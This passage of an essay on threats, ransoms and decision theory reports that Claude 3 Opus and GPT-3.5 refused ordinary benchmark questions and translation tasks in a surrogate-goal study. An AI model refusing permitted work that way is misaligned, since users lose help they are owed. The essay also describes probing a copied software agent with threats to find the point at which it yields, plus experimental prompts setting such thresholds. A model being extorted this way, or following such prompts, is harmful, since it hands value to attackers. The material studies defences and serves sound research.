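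Other gangs also have to find out about the investigators. If they hear only about the payment, the charity loses its R, just as if it had paid and done nothing else.

### Surrogate goals

A target can also keep its threshold unchanged and reduce the harm that follows a refusal. In 2017, Tobias Baumann described one way to do this, which he called a surrogate goal. The target comes to treat a harmless substitute as if it were the thing under threat.

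*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

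Surrogate goals could greatly reduce targets' losses. In the earlier example with hidden thresholds and rising preparation costs, three quarters of the targets paid 10 and the rest suffered a harm of 75, for an average loss of about 26. If every target had a surrogate goal, the same number would pay, but those that refused would lose nothing, so the average loss would fall to 7.5. The threatener would earn as much as before, so it would have no reason to resist the change. It would have a reason to resist a policy of refusal, which protects the target by reducing what the threatener earns.

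A surrogate goal is useless if the target keeps it secret, because Alice can only threaten the substitute if she knows about it. She also has to believe that the target cares about it. A charity's directors could announce that they would be as upset by a gang burning a pile of its own cash as by the death of a nurse, but no gang would believe them. It may be easier to convince people that software has a surrogate goal, if they can inspect or test the software.

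The substitute threat must also be as difficult for the threatener as the original. If burning money took less preparation than kidnapping a nurse, a surrogate goal would invite threats from people who could never have managed a kidnapping.

If the agent cares equally about the real harm and the surrogate, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening the harmless surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But someone who has never heard of the surrogate goal will still make the original threat, and the agent will then refuse more often than Bob would have wanted.

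### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could adopt the goal of preventing money from being burned. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumors would have cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas.

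The researchers compared four methods:

- **A single prompt.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the ordinary version, and then responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
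- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with further training for the translation step.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. In the last step, the model sees only an ordinary threat.

The researchers measured success by comparing how often the model gave in to a surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about three percentage points.

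Fine-tuning came closest to the original behavior, and the three-step method was a close second. The single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning also worked better when the training examples came from the model itself than when they came from a more powerful one.

The three-step method had the smallest side effects. To measure them, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one made a threat, and checked whether the agent would start protecting banknotes unnecessarily. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5% if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10% if it couldn't.

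The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores.

The instructions partly shaped how the models originally behaved. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the responses varied enough to test. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All these models were old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones might follow a single prompt more reliably.

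The experiments cover only the target's side. Nobody played Alice, so the results can't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might respond to hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to a burning pile of money would be.

### Agreeing on a ransom without disclosing limits

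Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure to set a ransom without disclosing either side's limit. They start with the case where both limits are known. If the company suffers a fixed loss unless it gets its files back, and both sides are patient, the company and the gang should settle halfway between their limits. A company that would pay up to 100 and a gang that would accept no less than 20 would agree on 60.

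A trusted program could calculate this midpoint without showing either side the other's figure, but the gang could still work out the company's limit from the price. The gang knows that its own limit is 20 and the price is 60, so the company's limit must be 100. Each side would also have a reason to lie to the program about its limit.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure uses chance to deal with the lying. One version works like this:

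1. The company enters the most it would pay, and the gang enters the least it would accept.
2. The program offers the gang a quarter of the company's limit with a probability of two thirds, and the whole limit otherwise.
3. If the offer is at least the gang's minimum, it becomes the price.
4. If the gang's minimum is higher than the offer but no higher than the company's limit, the program makes a counter-demand for the whole limit. The company pays it with a probability of one quarter. Otherwise the gang must release the files for nothing.
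5. If the gang's minimum is higher than the company's limit, there is no deal.

Suppose the company's limit is 80. A gang with a minimum of 10 gets 20 two thirds of the time and 80 one third of the time. A gang with a minimum of 30 gets 80 half the time and nothing half the time. Both average 40, half the company's limit. The designers can choose a fraction other than one quarter if they adjust the probabilities to keep this average.

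Zhang and colleagues argue that neither side can gain by lying, but their proof fails for some gangs. A gang with a minimum of 60 would receive an average of only 40 from this company, so it would prefer no deal. In general, a gang wants a deal only if half the company's limit is at least the gang's minimum. It can avoid the deals it doesn't want by entering double its true minimum.

If gangs do this, there will be no deal whenever the gang's true minimum is more than half the company's limit. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier procedure by Vakilinia and colleagues (2021) for this weakness.

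The encryption is more convincing. The procedure uses a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of a calculation. The company's computer builds the circuit, and the gang's computer runs it on encoded inputs but cannot read the company's figure. The gang obtains the code for its own figure without showing that figure to the company. Both sides supply random digits, which the program combines so that neither controls the outcome. In tests with both programs on one computer, the calculation took less than 53 milliseconds.

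But encryption can't hide what the answer reveals. Any positive price is either the company's stated limit or a known fraction of it. If the price is 20, the limit must be 20 or 80, and a gang that has read the company's accounts can probably tell which. It can then use the limit in its next attack or share it with other gangs. A flat price of 20 would reveal only that the company was willing to pay at least that much, but it would produce no deal with a gang that wanted 30.

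A price of zero causes a different problem. In the published version, the program outputs zero both when no deal is possible and when the gang must release the files for nothing. The gang can't tell which case applies, and it has little reason to honor a bet it has just lost.

### Disclosing a secret on conditions

A target would sometimes like to reveal its limit if it could control what happens next. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes commitment games, in which players make commitments before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because the other player does better by exploiting it. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010 that players make commitments that depend on one another's, such as promising to cooperate only with someone who has made the same promise.

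Disclosure can be conditional in the same way. In the extended version of Fearon's example, a state demanded just under $90 and risked war with a determined opponent. War was worth $30 to the state and $40 to that opponent. Suppose a determined opponent could prove how little it feared war, but would do so only if the state first committed to demand no more than $55 after seeing the proof. The opponent would then get $45 instead of $40, and the state would get $55 instead of $30. Less determined opponents would have no such proof and would face the same demand as before.

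This arrangement can harm weak opponents. If more than half of the opponents were determined, the state would, without it, have demanded just under $60 from all of them. As with the five charities, disclosure by the determined opponents would reveal that the rest were weak, and the state could then demand just under $90 from them.

The condition can also limit how the other side uses the secret. Before 1904, Japan might have shown Russia how much its army had improved if Russia could have bound itself not to use the information to prepare for war. But no government at the time could have checked such a promise.

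Computer programs might do better, because one program can inspect another's instructions. DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 proposal relies on this, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that it requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Revealing the code could also be self-defeating for a target whose code contains its capitulation threshold, because a threatener that reads the code to check the target's commitment may find the threshold too.

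### Handing over the decision

A target that doubts its own resolve can give the decision to someone or something that can't yield. Banks did this with the systems that tellers couldn't override, and a government can try to do it for a whole country by banning ransom payments. The charity might give control of its money to a trustee abroad whose contract forbids paying ransoms.

This arrangement deters only the gangs that know about it. Suppose a gang that hasn't heard of the trustee seizes a nurse, demands 10 and threatens a harm of 200, which it will certainly inflict if the trustee refuses. Without the trustee, the charity would have paid and lost only 10. If every informed gang stays away and every uninformed one attacks, the arrangement is worthwhile only if more than 95% of gangs know about it. If gangs usually demand 60, the figure is 70%.

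Letting the trustee roll a die to decide whether to pay would help a little. If the trustee always obeys the roll and pays just under 40% of the time, an attack by an uninformed gang costs about 124 on average instead of 200, and the share of gangs that need to know falls from 95% to about 92%. Using a trustee also removes the temptation to ignore the die.

Economists have long argued about whether hidden delegation can work. Critics such as Katz hold that a contract cannot serve as a commitment if the other side can't observe it (Fershtman and Gneezy 2001, *Strategic Delegation*). But Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found situations in which hidden delegation helps. The benefit depends partly on whether the game may be repeated, how likely the other side is to find out about the arrangement, and whether the delegate has instructions to follow or a financial incentive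 to be tough.

In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment with the ultimatum game, unobserved delegation reduced responders' share because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A gang might expect a hired negotiator to be generous with the charity's money, as the bank tellers were with the bank's. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything.

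Telling the gang about the trustee may not be enough, because anyone can claim that someone else makes the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could let a third party decide how to divide the money, but the responder couldn't check who had decided. A significant number of proposers chose the split themselves and blamed the third party. Kidnappers can use the same excuse by sending a messenger who says that only an absent boss can lower the demand. A charity that wants gangs to believe in its trustee would probably have to publish the contract and show that its board cannot dismiss the trustee while a nurse is in captivity.

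## Can an agent truthfully say that it never yields?

A charity that has handed its money to a trustee can truthfully say it will not pay, because it can't. An agent that keeps control of its money could truthfully say the same only if it would never have a good enough reason to pay. Some decision theorists believe an ideal agent would never have such a reason when someone threatened it in the hope that it would yield.

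### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The bank teller's rule, pH > D, compares what will happen if he pays with what will happen if he refuses. Causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, evaluates every choice this way. By the time the teller reads the note, the woman has already decided to threaten him, so he treats the threat as a fact he can't change.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out an alternative. An agent's choice is the output of a decision procedure, and other people may have predicted that output before the agent acts. A functional decision theorist chooses the output that would work out best, taking into account everything that depends on it, including those predictions. In updateless decision theory, which is closely related, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, even if another act would now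 benefit it more.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates the difference with an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to any message. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus will activate within a day unless the AI sends him $100 million. He is very cautious, so he will release it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

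If the AI follows causal decision theory, it will pay once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI's policy is to refuse, he foresees that too and doesn't release it. The refusing AI loses nothing, even though refusing would have cost it $50 million more than paying if the virus had been released.

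Refusal here is valuable even if nobody will ever threaten the AI again. The argument against fighting in Selten's chain-store paradox starts from the premise that the store won't fight in the last town. A store that chose its policy this way would fight there if the last competitor could predict its response, so the argument would fail.

The policy covers only threats that someone makes because the agent might yield. A driver who follows the same theory still swerves to avoid a boulder, because the boulder would have rolled down the hill whatever the driver's policy was. The driver also still pays a lender that would repossess the house after missed payments, regardless of that policy.

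Real threateners make mistakes. Suppose the researcher sometimes misjudges the AI, and is as likely to mistake an AI that refuses for one that gives in as the reverse.

| Chance of a misjudgment | Average loss if the AI's policy is to pay | Average loss if its policy is to refuse | Harm above which paying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0 | None |
| 0.1% | $99.9 million | $0.15 million | $99.9 billion |
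| 5% | $95 million | $7.5 million | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $80 million | $30 million | $400 million |
| 40% | $60 million | $60 million | $150 million |

An agent that chooses policies still has a capitulation threshold if threateners can misjudge it. When the researcher is wrong 5% of the time, the AI should be willing to pay to avert any harm above $1.9 billion, because a refuser would suffer that harm one time in 20. A causal decision theorist would pay to avert anything above $100 million, so choosing a policy raises the threshold 19-fold but leaves it finite. On these grounds, an agent could truthfully say that it never yields only if its threateners never mistook a refuser for a payer.

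To apply the theory, an agent has to know which facts about the world depend on its decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* offers no general method for working this out, and calls this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. If the researcher's prediction doesn't depend on what the AI's procedure would do, the case for refusing fails.

### Whose policy gives way?

The researcher in this story adapts to what he expects the AI to do. He might instead release the virus regardless, and leave the AI to adapt to him.

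Stuart Armstrong explores this possibility in *The Blackmail Equation*, his account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who wants hush money. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she pays, 10 passes from her to him. The baron can choose among four tactics:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Result for the baron | Result for the countess |
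|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she refuses | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron compares the results and picks the last tactic, and the countess pays. He can reason this way because he assumes she will know his tactic and treat it as fixed. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". They can't both hold it, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while also making the other respond to their own. A third person could hold it over the baron. Armstrong imagines the countess's brother, an archduke, promising to shoot the baron if he chooses blackmail.

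The model shows only that the countess will pay if she takes the baron's tactic as given. One reader of the post asked what would stop her from committing herself never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. A third objected that "first" means nothing for agents whose source code has committed them from the start to what they will do. If so, neither the countess nor the baron would need to commit before the other.

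Suppose each of them can be either adaptable, and choose a policy after learning the other's, or inflexible.

| | Adaptable countess | Countess who always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron who always threatens** | She pays (10, −10) | He reveals the affair (−100, −100) |
| **Adaptable baron** | Depends on who settles first | He keeps quiet (0, 0) |

An inflexible baron does better than one who keeps quiet if he has more than a 91% chance of meeting an adaptable countess. A countess who would otherwise expect to pay does better by being inflexible if fewer than 10% of barons always make the threat. If a baron and a countess each think that 95% of the other side is adaptable, both become inflexible and each loses 100.

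Neither functional nor updateless decision theory has a rule for which of two agents should give way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that two updateless agents are essentially playing chicken when both avoid basing their policies on each other's demands. The more each agent expects the other to give way, the more reason it has to stand firm, and the two may not start with the same expectations.

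An agent could avoid the collision by finding out its opponent's policy first. But if the opponent knows the agent will do this, it can commit to the threat. Even thinking hard about the opponent's incentives can reveal its policy, so an agent may be tempted to commit before it has thought much. It then risks binding itself permanently while it poorly understands the game and its opponent.

Defenders of refusal argue that a target should ignore a threatener's inflexibility if he adopted it because targets give way to inflexible people. They compare it to a boulder that someone rolls at a driver to make her swerve, which she should treat as part of a threat. If all targets ignored such inflexibility, nobody would gain by adopting it. This is a good reason for targets to adopt the policy together, but a threatener can likewise describe a target's refusal as stubbornness adopted to make him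 back down.

The two sides' losses may also break the symmetry, though not always in the target's favor. The baron needed a 91% chance of payment because revealing the affair would ruin him too. If he would lose only 1 by revealing it, a chance of just over 9% would be enough.

DiGiovanni also considers the proposal that agents should make fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, as in the rule for yielding at random. He thinks this solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or the other side chooses its policy in response. An agent that adopts the rule refuses to adapt to its opponent, so it can't be very confident that its opponent will adapt to it. Even if two agents both aim to follow functional decision theory, they can still make incompatible demands because they notice different evidence and model the situation differently.

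Yudkowsky suggested a procedure for agents that disagree about fairness. Each starts with the division it considers fair, perhaps 100 for each side. If the other disagrees, the agent offers outcomes that are worse for both but especially for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. When both do this, they should reach a bargain that wastes a little value but is much better than a fight, and neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

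The weakness DiGiovanni finds is that an agent may not want to take part. An agent that is confident its opponent will back down may worry that agreeing to a safe procedure would encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this as something the theory guarantees. He also points out that a causal decision theorist can commit to a policy in advance. An agent therefore doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse threats, and having one doesn't determine whether its opponent will back down.

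### Threats against a whole group

The most promising reason to expect threateners to give way is that targets can help one another. Every target gains when threats stop working, while threateners often compete for the same targets. But threateners also benefit from one another's firmness, because each threat one carries out makes the others' threats more believable.

When targets don't coordinate, refusing can be useless even for an agent that reasons perfectly. *Blackmail, continued* uses the example of American plea bargaining. A prosecutor threatens every defendant with an enormous sentence to get guilty pleas to lesser charges. For this to work, the prosecutor occasionally has to take someone to trial and secure the enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept a plea bargain gives the prosecutor a reason to choose her for that trial.

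Suppose a prosecutor faces 1,010 defendants. He gains 1 from each guilty plea and loses 10 from each trial. A defendant who pleads guilty loses 1, and one who refuses loses 20. If ten defendants refuse on principle and the rest plead guilty, the prosecutor still gains 900. The ten together lose 190 more than if they had pleaded guilty, and they haven't prevented any threats. At least 92 defendants would have to refuse before the prosecutor lost by threatening everyone.

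The essay concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes yield. Its readers proposed several ways to avoid this. The refusers could pool money for their defense, or the whole group could pay whichever defendant would lose the least by refusing. The refusers could also prove that they are different from everyone else, so that the prosecutor would have no reason to threaten them.

Proving that they never yield may not protect the refusers, because the prosecutor's treatment of them also influences the other defendants. Sparing the ten refusers would save him the 100 he spends on their trials. But if ten other defendants saw that refusers go free and also refused, he would lose ten pleas and have to pay for ten trials, which would cost him 110. One reader pointed out that the refusers' safety therefore depends on what defendants unlike them believe.

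Another reader, a doctor in Finland, described resisting relatives who threatened complaints and bad publicity unless he moved elderly patients into nursing homes. The worst that had happened was some badmouthing. In a couple of cases, though, he had made the decision the relatives wanted because it was also the right medical decision, and he worried about the signal this sent. An agent that never yields to threats will sometimes appear to have yielded, because others can't see its reasons.

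### What an honest agent can say

If an agent has a threshold, "I never yield" is false, though the agent may say it sincerely. For example, the people of dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional world, say they never give in to threats. One reader suggests that they believe this even though it isn't quite true, and that the belief is partly an aspiration, partly a comforting story for children and partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

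On this reading, schools in dath ilan teach an idealized game theory in which everyone defies threats, so people learn to defy them by reflex and expect their own threats to fail. The government imposes only penalties it would have reason to impose anyway. Threats are therefore rare and usually fail, so most people never see one succeed. Those who think about it carefully realize that an extreme enough threat would work, but they keep quiet because they consider it antisocial to advertise the limits of other people's resistance.

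The plot gives some support to this. In one episode, a high official kills herself to make a point to the government. In theory the government should ignore the gesture, because rewarding it would encourage more. It gives way anyway, as she had predicted. The story can't show that real people would benefit from a similar belief, since its author decides how often threats succeed.

Like the careful minority, the charity's board knows about its own exception. It has at least three options when a journalist asks whether it pays ransoms.

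A charity that would sometimes pay a ransom could say, "We never pay," but this would be a lie, and the charity can't tell it only to gangs. A nurse who believes it may turn down a post she would have accepted if she had known the truth. The lie also may not deter many gangs, since any charity can make the same claim.

The charity could say, "Our policy is to refuse ransom demands." This is true if the charity follows that policy in ordinary cases, and the burned truck is good evidence that it does. Many listeners will assume the policy has no exceptions, so the statement can mislead them without being false. The charity could reduce that risk by adding that it doesn't discuss whether it would ever make an exception.

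Finally, it could decline to answer, which is honest but may reveal that it has a threshold. Suppose gangs trust what charities say, and that 50 of 100 charities would never pay while the other 50 have thresholds. If all 50 absolute refusers say so and the rest decline to answer, the gangs can infer that every silent charity has a threshold. If 40 of the absolute refusers also decline, a silent charity has a 56% chance of having a threshold, only slightly above the original 50%. But the absolute refusers have little reason to stay silent, since saying "never" would be both true and useful to them, so this is another case of unravelling.

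Silence reveals more when it comes from an agent known for honesty. Gangs learn nothing from the answers or silences of a charity that lies whenever it is convenient. But if the charity has never lied, they can infer from its silence that it could not truthfully say "never". It can prevent this inference only by declining to answer from the beginning, before anyone has a particular reason to ask, and by doing so even if it has no threshold.

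An agent can also make "never" true by defining "threat" narrowly. Suppose bandits demand half a village's wheat and would otherwise kill the farmers and take all of it. Under the policy that functional decision theorists recommend, the farmers may hand over the wheat, because the bandits would profit from attacking even if they knew that the farmers never yield. If the farmers don't count such a demand as a threat, they can say that they never give in to threats, but anyone who uses "threat" in its ordinary sense will misunderstand them.

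What the charity says about itself also affects other charities. Suppose secrecy protects a group of similar charities, and gangs know that the charities' thresholds are within 5 of one another. If one charity admits that its threshold is 50, a threat of 55 will work on them all, and that threat is profitable at the earlier preparation cost of 0.11 a unit. The admission exposes charities that never agreed to disclose anything. The careful people of dath ilan have the same reason to keep quiet, which is a better reason than protecting themselves.

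What the charity owes its own staff is a separate question. A nurse deciding whether to work in a dangerous region has a strong claim to know whether her employer would pay a ransom for her, but if she knew, kidnappers could force the information out of her. The charity could instead tell her honestly that it has made a decision but won't tell anyone what it is, and that she should take the post only if she could accept either answer.

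### Agents that others can read

A charity can decline to answer because nobody can look inside its directors' heads. Some agents don't have this option.

Economists and computer scientists study games between programs that can read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't read each other's code will both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots will cooperate, and neither can exploit the other. More flexible programs can use Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to cooperate without being copies.

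Besides software, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) counts the weights of an AI model, a company's bylaws and a country's constitution as programs, provided that the other players can inspect how they work. The charity's published contract with its trustee would also qualify.

If others can read how an agent decides, an agent that refuses every threat benefits because it no longer has to persuade anyone. An agent with a threshold is worse off, because others can see that it is lying if it says it never yields, and can find the threshold even if it says nothing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Kovařík and colleagues that reflects both effects. When agents can give up some payoff to simulate one another, they can cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but simulation can also leave them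 worse off by making new threats possible.

Sometimes an agent's instructions state the threshold explicitly. For their tests of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues instructed language models never to give in to silly or ineffective threats and to "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats." The instructions included examples of weak threats, such as a protester's warning that he would stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer dropped a product. These instructions were written for an experiment, but if a business gave similar ones to a real agent, anyone who obtained them would know what kind of threat to make.

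Deleting the instructions wouldn't necessarily help, because a gang with a copy of a software agent could find the threshold by threatening the copy. The seven threats that the earlier gang made to find a threshold of 70 cost more than they brought in. Making the same threats to a copy would cost almost nothing, and it wouldn't harm anyone or alert the owner. If the owner had sold the same software to 1,000 companies, the gang would have found the threshold for all of them at once.

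An adversary who knows how an agent reasons may not need a threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, then asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't.

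The researcher can't cause or prevent the scandal. But once the agent has received the message, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent pays. It loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that would refuse. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because paying doesn't change whether there is a scandal.

A target might protect itself by letting others read only part of its program. The program could prove that it refuses every threat below 50 without showing how it responds to larger ones. If its threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 100 and the threatener loses 0.11 per unit of harm, no threat would be profitable on average, just as when hidden thresholds ranged from 0 to 100. It would be hard, though, to stop the threatener from running the hidden part of the program.

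Readable code also lets threateners commit to their threats. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents may miss gains from cooperation if they can't make credible commitments. But they also list threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers of commitment. A program whose code shows that it can't call off an attack is in the same position as Armstrong's baron. If its target's code shows that it can't give in, the attack will still go ahead.

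The remedies they list include limits on commitment power, monitoring that preserves privacy, and letting agents simulate and inspect one another. Letting agents inspect one another would help two honest traders, but it would also expose a target's threshold. Another remedy is to keep humans in the loop. If a manager has to approve every payment that a company's software makes, nobody can find the company's threshold by reading the code, but a gang can still phone the manager and threaten the company that way.
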